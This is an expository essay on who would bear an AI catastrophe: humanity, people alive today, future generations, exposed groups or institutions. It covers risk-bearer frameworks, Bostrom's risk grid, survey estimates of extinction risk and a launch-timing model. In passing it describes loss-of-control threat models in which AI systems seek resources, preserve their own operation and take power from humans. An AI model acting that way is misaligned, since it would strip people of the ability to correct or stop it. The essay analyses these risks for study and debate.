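# Who bears the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI: humanity, people alive today, future people, particular groups or institutions

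## What it means to bear a catastrophic risk

Researchers, governments and AI companies have warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Most of these warnings concern general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks and increasingly acts on its own as an agent. The companies that train the most capable of these systems are known as frontier developers. The warnings often do not specify the *risk bearer*, meaning who or what would suffer the catastrophe. It could be the human species, people alive today, people not yet born, certain groups more than others, or the institutions of the state. What counts as a loss, and what would count as protection, depends on who or what the risk bearer is.

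The catastrophes are of three main kinds: misuse, loss of control and gradual loss of human influence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses nearly the same split. In misuse, people use an AI system to do harm, such as designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid, and the system itself may work exactly as its makers intended. In loss of control, a system pursues a goal nobody meant it to have and people can no longer correct or stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that this requires neither consciousness nor hostility, because extra resources and continued operation can help a system reach many different goals. Gradual loss of human influence may happen while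 everyone stays alive and well off. Companies, ministries and armies hand one decision after another to AI systems, come to depend on them, and eventually lose any realistic way of taking the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not amount to this, since people may keep both the right and the ability to change the arrangement.

### Who causes, decides, bears and gains

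The phrase "AI risk" does not distinguish between four roles: causing a risk, deciding to take it, bearing it and gaining from it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses three of them in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), a method that sorts the people concerned into the risk-exposed, the beneficiaries and the decision-makers, and then looks for ethically troubling combinations of roles. One person can hold several roles at once. A driver decides to drive, gains from the trip and may die in a crash. This troubles us less than a factory owner profiting from fumes that only the neighbours breathe.

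*Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) sets out the method's seven questions and applies them to nuclear power. Several apply to AI with little change. How much say do the people exposed to the risk have over it? Do they have the relevant information? Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or include in the decision? Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure?

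Causing a risk needs to be considered separately because the chain from an AI developer to a victim can be long. Suppose a criminal gang uses a freely downloadable model to break into a hospital's computers. The gang causes the harm, but the developer decided to release the model and a government decided to allow the release. The patients bear the risk, while the developer's investors and millions of ordinary users benefit. Some of those users may be patients in that hospital. If humans lose control of an AI system, the system is the immediate cause of harm and no human wants the outcome, but humans still decided to build and deploy it.

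In one survey, AI experts rated the public as highly vulnerable to AI risks but less responsible than developers for addressing them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their ratings. The experts scored the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of actor on 24 AI risks, using scales from 1 to 5. For AI users and for members of the public whom AI affects, the median vulnerability score was 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. The public's responsibility score was mostly 2 or 3. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 on responsibility and typically 3 or 4 on vulnerability, mainly to lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulatory action. The experts rated firms that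 supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable.

These scores are expert opinion, and they describe roles, not separate groups of people. An engineer at a frontier developer is also a member of the public, and human extinction would kill the engineer too. In the worst cases, then, the people who make the decisions share the danger, but they have more say than everyone else and usually get a larger share of the gains.

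Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to catastrophic risk, in that firms capture the private gains from frontier development but do not factor the costs of the risk into decisions about what to release and how far to scale. For regulators, this separation between private gains and the costs of risk raises a question of authority. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) treats two questions as central to understanding risk regulation: who decides which risks are acceptable, and to whom those risks pertain.

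### Hazard, exposure, sensitivity and vulnerability

Two people who nominally bear the same risk can face very different prospects. Disaster researchers have terms for describing such differences. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines a *hazard* as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. *Exposure* is the extent to which a bearer lies in the hazard's path. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's terminology entry *Exposure* (2017) gives the number of people or types of assets in an area as possible measures. *Sensitivity* is how badly the hazard harms a bearer it reaches. *Vulnerability* combines exposure and sensitivity.

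An invented example shows how hazard, exposure and sensitivity combine. An AI agent finds a flaw in a program that stores patient records, and criminals use the flaw to shut the program down in two countries on the same day. In the first country, 90 of 100 hospitals run the program, but they keep recent backups and their staff have practised working on paper, so each loses one day. In the second country, only 30 of 100 hospitals run it, but they have no usable backups and each loses twenty days. The hazard is the same and the first country is three times as exposed, yet it loses 90 hospital-days while the second loses 600, because the second country's hospitals are more sensitive to the shutdown.

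The defences in this example are ordinary. The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026) describes some hospitals that keep regular backups and rehearse their recovery, and others that run old software that is hard to update. It also cites a count of more than 65 cyberattacks that disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026, including by diverting ambulances and cancelling operations. AI is already part of the wider threat. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covers a 2026 survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals, in which 84% of ransomware victims reported that their attackers had used AI. The survey comes from Semperis, which sells cybersecurity, and victims have limited knowledge of the tools their attackers use.

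A recent real attack had the same structure as the invented one. In early November 2026 hackers tampered with refrigerators in shops in eight European countries, and retailers had to throw away large quantities of food, according to *French blood banks hit alongside cyberattack on European supermarkets* (2026). Three French blood banks suffered a similar attack at about the same time. James (2026), in *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit*, relays a French press report that the attackers changed a setting from about minus 30 degrees Celsius to 110. Alarms alerted staff, who work round the clock, and they saved the blood by moving it to refrigerators with no network connection. Help Net Security's *Cyberattack hits French blood banks* (2026) notes that the blood service supplies some 1,900 healthcare facilities, so a slower response could have hurt patients far from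 the three sites. Nobody knew at the time who was behind the attacks, and it is not known whether AI played any part in them.

Saeri and colleagues define exposure as the extent to which an actor's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. On that definition, a country that uses little AI has little exposure. Bengio and colleagues estimate that adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with more than 50% in some countries elsewhere. But people who don't use AI can still be harmed by it, so a wider definition that includes them is more useful for catastrophes. A hospital that has never used AI can lose its records to an attacker who does, and a pathogen developed with AI can infect people who don't own a computer.

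The same terms can be applied to the survival of the human species. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) defines existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. Because exposure is a separate factor, "vulnerability" in this formula means roughly what "sensitivity" means above. The paper criticizes earlier research for concentrating on hazards, especially single events that could directly cause human extinction. Weak institutions, or a loss of public trust in the authorities, can turn a survivable shock into something worse. Even a danger from AI well short of *superintelligence* (AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work) could therefore start a chain of failures that ends in extinction.

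### The grid of scope and severity

The study of existential risk had its own starting point. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace it as a unified field to the early 2000s and place its contact with disaster studies in a later wave of work. Its best-known classification comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by scope, the size of the group at risk, and by intensity, how badly each member of the group would suffer. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, redrew the grid in 2013 with more levels. Leaving out harms too small to notice, it looks like this, with Bostrom's own examples:

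| Scope | Endurable: serious harm, but life is not ruined | Crushing: death, or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life |
|---|---|---|
| Personal: one person | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local: one region or distinct group | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global: all or much of the present population | Thinning of the ozone layer | A short-lived global tyranny |
| Trans-generational: numerous generations | A dark age | Ageing |
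| Pan-generational: all or almost all future generations | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential catastrophe |

An *existential catastrophe*, in the bottom right corner, is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. A *global catastrophe* causes harm on a world scale, but humanity could still recover. It falls in the global row, or in the row below if the damage lasts for generations. An engineered pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe. A pandemic that killed everyone would be existential, as would a world in which AI systems held power and people had no way to regain it.

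Existential catastrophes differ from other catastrophes in whether humanity can recover. Sienicki and Sienicki count a catastrophe as non-existential if humans survive, enough of civilisation remains or can return, and people keep or can recover meaningful influence over their future. A disaster can meet some of these conditions but not others. The claim that AI could cause extinction also needs a separate argument, because people live in scattered places and varied circumstances, and evidence that AI could cause terrible disruption does not show that it could reach all of them.

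Researchers agree much less on where a global catastrophe begins. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic once it affects about 10% of the world's population. Saeri and colleagues define catastrophic harm as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. Their panel gave a 21.5% probability of such harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 if organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards. A large enough financial loss would meet that definition without any deaths, so the figure is not an estimate of the probability of mass death or extinction.

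IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* objects that the grid's personal, local and global levels describe how far a harm spreads in space, while the level above them describes how long it lasts. This flaw matters for the question of who bears a risk, because a harm can be narrow in space and very long in time. For example, the permanent enslavement of one people would fall on all of that people's descendants and nobody else, and no single row fits it well.

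The same event can also fall into several categories, depending on who suffers the loss. Bostrom's 2002 example is a decade-long Nazi-style regime, which could be terminal for many individuals and for the ethnic groups it persecuted, but would be endurable for humanity as a whole because humanity could eventually recover.

### Five candidate bearers

Safety rules in other fields already protect more than one bearer of risk. One of the International Atomic Energy Agency's ten fundamental principles of nuclear safety, which Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand reproduce, requires that no individual bear an unacceptable risk of harm. Another protects people and the environment, now and in the future. Writers on AI have proposed five main bearers, which overlap, and the meaning of "humanity" is disputed.

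| Candidate bearer | What is counted | What protection would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity as a whole | Whether humankind survives and keeps its long-term potential | Preventing extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss |
| People alive today | Deaths, injuries and other losses among people who already exist | Lowering the chance that each of them dies or suffers serious harm |
| Future people | Lives not yet begun: whether anyone lives them, and how well | Keeping good lives possible for later generations |
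| Groups more exposed than others | How harm falls across groups, and how badly the worst-hit fare | Reducing exposure and sensitivity where they are highest |
| States and public institutions | Whether governments, courts, elections and essential services still work | Preserving the capacity to govern and to keep services running |

The hypothetical attack on the hospitals would cause almost no loss in the first row. For people alive today, the loss would be deaths and delayed treatment; for exposed groups, the gap between 90 lost hospital-days and 600; and for public institutions, a health service that stopped working. A slow, permanent transfer of power to AI systems could produce nearly the opposite pattern, with no deaths but a total loss in the first row.

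## Humanity as a whole

The broadest possible bearer of the risk is humanity itself, understood as a single whole that has lasted about two hundred thousand years and could last far longer. The people alive at any moment are only its current members. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that even the world wars and the Black Death, though tragic for the people they struck, were "mere ripples" for humankind as a whole, because they did not determine the long-term fate of the species. He classified even genocide as a local risk.

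### A potential as well as lives

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 definition required extinction to be "premature" and the lost potential to be for "desirable" development. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that Ord's wording covers extinction without naming it, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Greaves also explains why extinction has to be premature to count. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, and an ending as late as physics allows has no bearing on any decision.

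These definitions cover the loss of humanity's potential as well as the loss of lives. Ord describes three ways of losing that potential: humans go extinct, civilisation collapses and can never recover, or civilisation survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible form. In the third case, billions of people might still be alive.

Bostrom's 2013 classification is based on "technological maturity", a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible. In its four categories, humanity dies out before reaching maturity, survives but never reaches it, reaches it in a badly and irreversibly flawed way, or reaches it in good order but later ruins its prospects. In one flawed outcome that directly involves AI, machines replace people and build a rich and capable civilisation but have no conscious experience, so there is arguably nobody to enjoy it.

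### Who belongs to humanity

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species *Homo sapiens*, because the biological category may not match what we have reason to value. It need not be a catastrophe if our descendants evolved or altered themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, but permanently losing the chance of such a change might be. Ord's wording sounds narrower, but Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that Ord would include any new moral agents that humans create. An AI system that could weigh moral reasons and act on them would then belong to humanity and bear some of the risk.

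Greaves argues that an impartial observer need not see a catastrophe if AI systems replaced humans as the dominant beings on Earth, provided those systems were both intelligent and sentient, meaning capable of good and bad experiences. Even a takeover by AI that lacked sentience might not be a catastrophe if that AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

Greaves includes effects on other creatures in the value of humanity's future, so animal suffering can make that future worse, but animals are not part of the group whose survival is in question. Some people hold that humans harm other species so much that our early extinction would be a net gain.

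Warnings about AI often describe a threat to "us". In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks who "us" includes, and whether a superintelligent AI could be one of us. The answer depends on what kind of thing a person is. According to animalism, each of us is a biological organism, so no non-biological AI could be one of us, and we would be extinct if only machines survived. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self that continues to exist through some continuity of memory, intention, character or consciousness. This approach also excludes digital machines if consciousness needs living tissue. But if a mind depends only on the right functional organisation, whatever it is made of, a conscious AI with the right mental continuity might count as one of us, and its survival could mean that some of us had survived.

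Sauchelli tests these theories on a harder case, in which the environment decays so badly that people can survive only by gradually replacing almost everything except their brains with artificial parts. Even if this works for everybody, an animalist has to call it extinction, because the original organisms are gone. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree, and suggests that they should prefer the psychological approach. But that approach also has an odd result, because if continuity of memory is essential to our survival, an event that wiped everyone's memory could be an existential catastrophe even if every human body stayed alive and healthy. Sauchelli does not choose between the theories, but doubts that current kinds of AI could count as some of us, because it is unclear whether digital systems can have our kind of consciousness.

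Finneron-Burns defines humanity more narrowly, as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and argues that it could end while *Homo sapiens* still exists. This would happen if a handful of survivors could feed themselves but never rebuild the population, if a virus took away everyone's ability to reason, or if every life were wretched. On this view, humanity would also end if machines replaced us, even machines that could do everything we do, because it matters to us that our own kind does these things. Sauchelli objects that a feeling of kinship needs further justification before it can guide policy.

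If conscious machines could carry on science, art and moral progress, anyone who values only the abilities has to explain why we should try to delay human extinction instead of building worthy successors first. Finneron-Burns cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argued in 2017 that we should engineer our own extinction so that resources could go to artificial beings with better lives.

The dispute over who belongs to humanity makes little difference to the dangers most discussed in the AI debate. Bostrom, Greaves and Finneron-Burns would all count it as a catastrophe for humanity if an unconscious AI system killed everyone and left nothing of value behind. They would disagree about a peaceful handover to conscious machines with good lives, which only Bostrom and Greaves could accept.

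### Why the whole might come first

One argument for treating humanity as the risk bearer is that everybody would share the same fate. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if any company or group builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". If they are right, the differences between people that affect who is harmed in other disasters would not matter. Good backups and practised staff can keep one country's hospitals open while another's close, but no comparable preparation would save anyone from superintelligence.

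The argument has two gaps. A global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone, so Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence that the harm would spread, that attempts to stop it would fail, and that nobody would survive or adapt. And even if everyone died, that would not show that humanity itself was harmed. The loss could be eight billion individual deaths, with no further loss to humanity as a whole.

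Human extinction may involve a loss beyond the deaths of individuals. Billions of people will die, many of them horribly and early, even if humanity never goes extinct. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that what seems to matter is that others will outlive them. Some philosophers say this matters because many good lives could still follow. If the absence of those lives is a loss to anyone, it is a loss to future people. Others hold that humanity already has value and that we should conserve it, as we conserve other valuable things.

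Johann Frick's 2017 paper "On the Survival of Humanity" defends the conservation view. According to Finneron-Burns, Frick thinks humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. This value lies in capacities such as complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art and a sense of history. Frick also thinks that humanity should survive in a flourishing state. In one of Frick's examples, each generation lives and dies without knowing that any earlier one existed, and starts again from nothing. The species survives in this example without much of what we mean by humanity.

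People who object to extinction only because it prevents happy lives seem unable to say why many trillions of people living at once, followed by extinction, would be worse than the same number living over a much longer period. Frick can answer that we can have a reason to make humanity last without having a reason to make it larger, because cherishing something does not commit us to wanting more instances of it.

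Finneron-Burns finds a weakness in this reply. We can cherish the Great Sphinx without building a second one, because the first one lasts. People die, so humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old. Conserving humanity therefore commits us to creating some new people, and Frick's principle does not specify how many. This gap does not defeat the principle, since keeping a forest alive does not require planting as many trees as possible. Frick also disagrees with Beard and Kaczmarek's *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2020) about whether unlived lives can explain what is wrong with extinction.

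Bostrom quotes a similar idea from the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes the future of humanity as a vast shared project. It includes the search for a more just society, for knowledge and for new art, as well as people's hopes for their grandchildren. Adams thinks we owe this project some loyalty, and an existential catastrophe would cut it short. Neither Frick's argument nor Adams's depends on adding up happiness across billions of future lives, so someone can reject utilitarianism and still count humanity as a risk bearer. Their arguments leave open how much weight humanity as a whole should have against its living members. Finneron-Burns points out that people could accept worse lives so that humanity lasts longer, or choose better lives even if humanity ends sooner, and is unsure whether the value of humanity could ever outweigh the suffering involved.

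### The probability of existential catastrophe

If humanity as a whole bears the risk, the natural measure of the danger is the probability of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom turned this into a rule called *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Suppose one policy would cut the probability of existential catastrophe from 10% to 9%, while another would leave it at 10% but prevent a recoverable disaster that would kill ten million people. Under maxipok, the first policy is better. Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb, and accepts that morality has other aims.

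Nobody can calculate this probability from past cases, so all the estimates rest on judgement, and they differ enormously. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses a large 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. In February 2026, organisers surveyed people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in existential risk and AI safety. Imagining the Digital Future's January 2026 essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* gives one writer's view. Yudkowsky and Soares make the starkest claim.

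| Estimate | Whose judgement | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2,778 researchers who had published at top AI venues | AI causes extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Half gave 5% or more |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Imagining the Digital Future, January 2026 | One essayist | Humanity completely disempowered and extinct | Could be more likely than not |
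| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Two authors | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques | Will happen |

These are answers to different questions. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence, so a person could accept it and still give a low overall probability because they expect governments to prevent that. According to Lawfare, the book's focus is what would happen if engineers succeeded. The January 2026 essay calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. The summit survey's question covered the period up to 2100 and, as published, did not single out AI, so the answers could include deaths from other causes such as nuclear war.

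The two surveys also reached different people. Those who attend a summit on existential security usually already believe the danger is serious, which probably raises their estimates. They have also thought about it longer than most AI researchers, which may make their estimates better informed. The surveys alone are not enough to separate these effects.

The way a survey asks its questions may also affect its results. Scientific American objects to asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe that the survey has already described to them. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) makes the same complaint and contrasts the AI Impacts survey with one from University College London, which let respondents describe their worries in their own words. The article is secondhand, so its 3% figure deserves little weight, but the contrast is useful because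 open questions show which dangers come to mind first. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5% and still answer an open question with misinformation or job losses.

Intelligibberish also cites a finding that only 21% of surveyed experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the theory that advanced AI systems would tend to seek resources and try to preserve themselves whatever their final goals. It adds that experts who knew more about AI safety theory worried more. Learning the theory may have persuaded them, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read about it.

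### Why the endpoint has to come first

Even people who agree about how AI will develop can give very different probabilities if they have different outcomes in mind. Sienicki and Sienicki devote much of their October 2026 paper to this problem. The paper is a failure-mode analysis: it sets out the steps by which AI could lead to disaster and the safeguards that would have to fail along the way. It gives no numerical estimate of its own. Before anyone tries to produce one, it argues, they should say which of three endpoints they mean:

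- *Human extinction:* no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- *Irreversible civilisational collapse:* people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- *Permanent human disempowerment:* people may be numerous and well off, but they have permanently lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, along with any realistic way of regaining it.

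Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and let *Q* be the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints if *C* happens. The total probability of an existential outcome has two parts:

P(existential) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without C)

The final term covers futures with no sudden catastrophe, such as a slow and permanent transfer of decisions from institutions to AI systems. Suppose the chance of *C* is 10%, and humanity would escape all three endpoints in 90% of those cases. The chance of a catastrophe that leads to at least one endpoint is then 1%. Adding a 4% chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe brings the total to 5%. Two forecasters who agree on all these numbers will therefore report different risks if one counts only sudden disasters (1%) and the other includes gradual disempowerment (5%).

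Adding separate estimates for the endpoints can also mislead, because the endpoints may overlap and the estimates do not show by how much. Suppose the chance of irreversible collapse is 3% and the chance of permanent disempowerment is 6%. The chance of at least one of them is 9% if they never happen together, but 6% if every irreversible collapse also leaves the survivors permanently disempowered.

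Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against treating a low chance of recovery as proof that recovery is impossible. A society that has not recovered after a century may still do so later. Anyone who claims a loss is permanent has to explain what would keep blocking recovery, and evidence of severe damage is not enough. The endpoint also affects which precautions make sense. Stored food and isolated shelters might help some people survive a pandemic, but they would do little to stop a prosperous society from permanently handing over its decisions.

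### Whose idea of a good future

A more basic objection is that "potential" already assumes someone's idea of a good future. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the standard definitions come from what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs: that people should explore ways of living beyond present human limits, that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now. They give the example of a world in which people live sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's classification, this is an existential catastrophe because the world never reaches technological maturity, and it belongs in the same category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would find this very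 strange.

Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that the underlying beliefs are unusual. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. The membership survey doesn't measure how many people outside the association share its ideas, and Cremer and Kemp accept that nobody knows how the wider public would answer. They also accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct. They worry that a small, well-funded group is advising governments on the fate of everyone else and could recommend measures that do more harm than good.

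Bostrom concedes part of the point. He writes in the 2013 paper that descriptive criteria are enough to identify extinction and permanent stagnation, but that calling a future "flawed" or "ruined" takes a value judgement. This does not fully answer the objection, because calling technological stagnation a catastrophe is also a value judgement, even if we can describe a stagnant world in neutral terms.

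Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. The simplest way would be to define existential risk as the risk of human extinction alone, since people with very different values could agree on whether any humans were still alive. But Greaves finds extinction-only definitions too narrow, because they leave out a war that permanently reduces the survivors to subsistence and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the world forever. For AI this would be a large omission, since permanent disempowerment is one of the main outcomes people fear. An extinction-only definition would also leave some questions of value open, such as whether machine successors count as survivors and whether early extinction would be enormously bad, which some moral theories deny.

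Another reply is to keep the term "potential" without specifying what it is a potential for. Bostrom suggests that we may not yet know what the best future would be like, so we should preserve our ability to find out and to change course. Someone who wants a quiet agricultural world and someone who wants to settle other planets could both support that. But the state Bostrom hopes humanity will reach includes far greater technological capabilities, which the first person might see as a threat.

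Greaves shows why it is hard to leave "potential" undefined. If it means the best future that is still possible, then a global dictatorship with a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out and a 1% chance of being overthrown would leave humanity's potential intact. The dictatorship would therefore not count as an existential catastrophe, which seems wrong. Greaves argues that we can avoid this result only by considering how likely each future is and how good it would be, which makes a loss of potential equivalent to a loss of expected value. But we can't calculate expected value without first deciding what is valuable, and Cremer and Kemp did not want a small group to make that decision for everyone.

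Forecasters could avoid some of the dispute by giving separate probabilities for extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and letting readers judge how bad each would be. This works best for extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that deciding whether humanity has been disempowered involves judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

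## People alive today

Human extinction would mean the deaths of about eight billion people, whatever further value humanity as a whole may have. If people alive today bear the risk, the size of a danger depends on how many of them it would kill, or how many years of life they would lose. The usual measure is *expected deaths*, which multiplies the number of deaths in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds the results. A 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

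This position draws on the *person-affecting view*, according to which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. An AI catastrophe would clearly be worse for the people it killed, but it is much less clear that it would be worse for descendants who never came to exist. On the impersonal view, their missing lives still count as a loss. The position also requires few moral assumptions, since almost everyone agrees that the deaths of existing people would be terrible, while the value of humanity's long-term potential is disputed.

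Ordinary death looks like a more serious danger when only people alive today are counted. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. These deaths don't threaten humanity's survival, so they count for little when the species is treated as the risk bearer. But ordinary death is the most certain threat living people face, and a technology that could postpone it might be worth a considerable risk to them.

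### A gamble on longer lives

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) works out how large that risk could be. It considers only the interests of people who already exist, leaving out the future generations that were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom compares developing AI to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. The patient may die on the operating table, but will soon die without the operation, and could gain many healthy years if it succeeds.

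The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could reverse ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

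Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. At exactly 97%, people would have an average of 42 years left, two more than without superintelligence.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

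x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is a person's annual risk of death without superintelligence, and m₁ is that risk after a successful launch. Similarly, q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. If the annual risk never changes, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so 40 years corresponds to an m₀ of 2.5%.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, with no change in quality, the threshold would fall to about 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the threshold would be 67%. Even 33% is far above the risk most people would tolerate from any other technology.

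### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. Safety research may reduce the danger, but some of the people now alive will die during the wait. To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that the probability of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction *g* each year. The delay that gives existing people the longest life expectancy is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g)

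If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these results for the original assumptions of 40 and 1,400 years:

| Initial risk that everyone dies | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 3 years | 3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 9 years | 7 years | 4 years |
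| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 9 years | 5 years |
| Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile | 69% | 32% | 19% | 10% | 3% |

The percentages in the top row are relative, so a 5% annual improvement cuts a 50% risk to 47.5% in the first year. Waiting that year raises the chance of a successful launch by a twentieth, from 50% to 52.5%, while about one person in forty dies. Waiting is worthwhile at first, but each further year adds less safety as the remaining risk shrinks. After nine years the risk has fallen to 32%, and the deaths during another year of waiting would about cancel out the gain in safety.

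By then the average person can expect 774 years of life, compared with 700 from an immediate launch. A 40-year wait would reduce the risk to about 6%, but only 37% of the people alive at the start would live to benefit, and average life expectancy would drop to about 507 years. Shorter waits are better if safety progress is very fast or very slow, because fast progress soon removes the need to wait and slow progress does little to reduce the risk.

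The best launch date also depends on how people value later benefits, how much better life would become, and how people feel about risk. Many people care less about benefits that come later, which economists represent with a discount rate. Discounting reduces the value of the distant centuries that superintelligence might add to people's lives, so it usually favours a longer wait. But if a successful launch would also make life much better, impatient people will want that better life sooner. Risk aversion also favours waiting. Few people would toss a coin for double their remaining lifespan or immediate death, which suggests that an extra decade is worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries.

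In the example with a 50% initial risk and 5% annual progress, the basic delay is 9 years. A 3% discount rate raises it to 15 years. Assuming life after the launch is twice as good brings it down to 6, and adding a level of risk aversion typical in health economics returns it to about 9.

These calculations assume that people could launch superintelligence on any date they chose. In reality they must build it first, and Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after it is built, when researchers can test the actual system and use its abilities to help with the work. In many versions of the model, the best plan is therefore to develop the capability quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, choosing the launch date in response to the results does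 better than fixing it in advance.

A medical breakthrough that did not need superintelligence could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would involve today. Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. He does not estimate how likely it is, although the case for hurrying depends heavily on superintelligence being the only route to long life.

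### Who should want it sooner

The best launch date differs from person to person. Suppose again that the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year. Someone with 10 years left to live would do best with an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left would do best to wait about 15 years. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should rationally accept more risk than people who are young and secure. They have less to lose if the launch goes wrong, more to gain if it goes well, and in many cases less time to wait for better odds.

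Poor countries have younger populations. Bostrom argues that this narrows the gap in remaining life expectancy between rich and poor countries but doesn't close it, so poorer people can still expect to die sooner on average.

These differences carry more weight under *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If the worst off would gain most from an early launch, the best wait for the population as a whole is shorter on this view.

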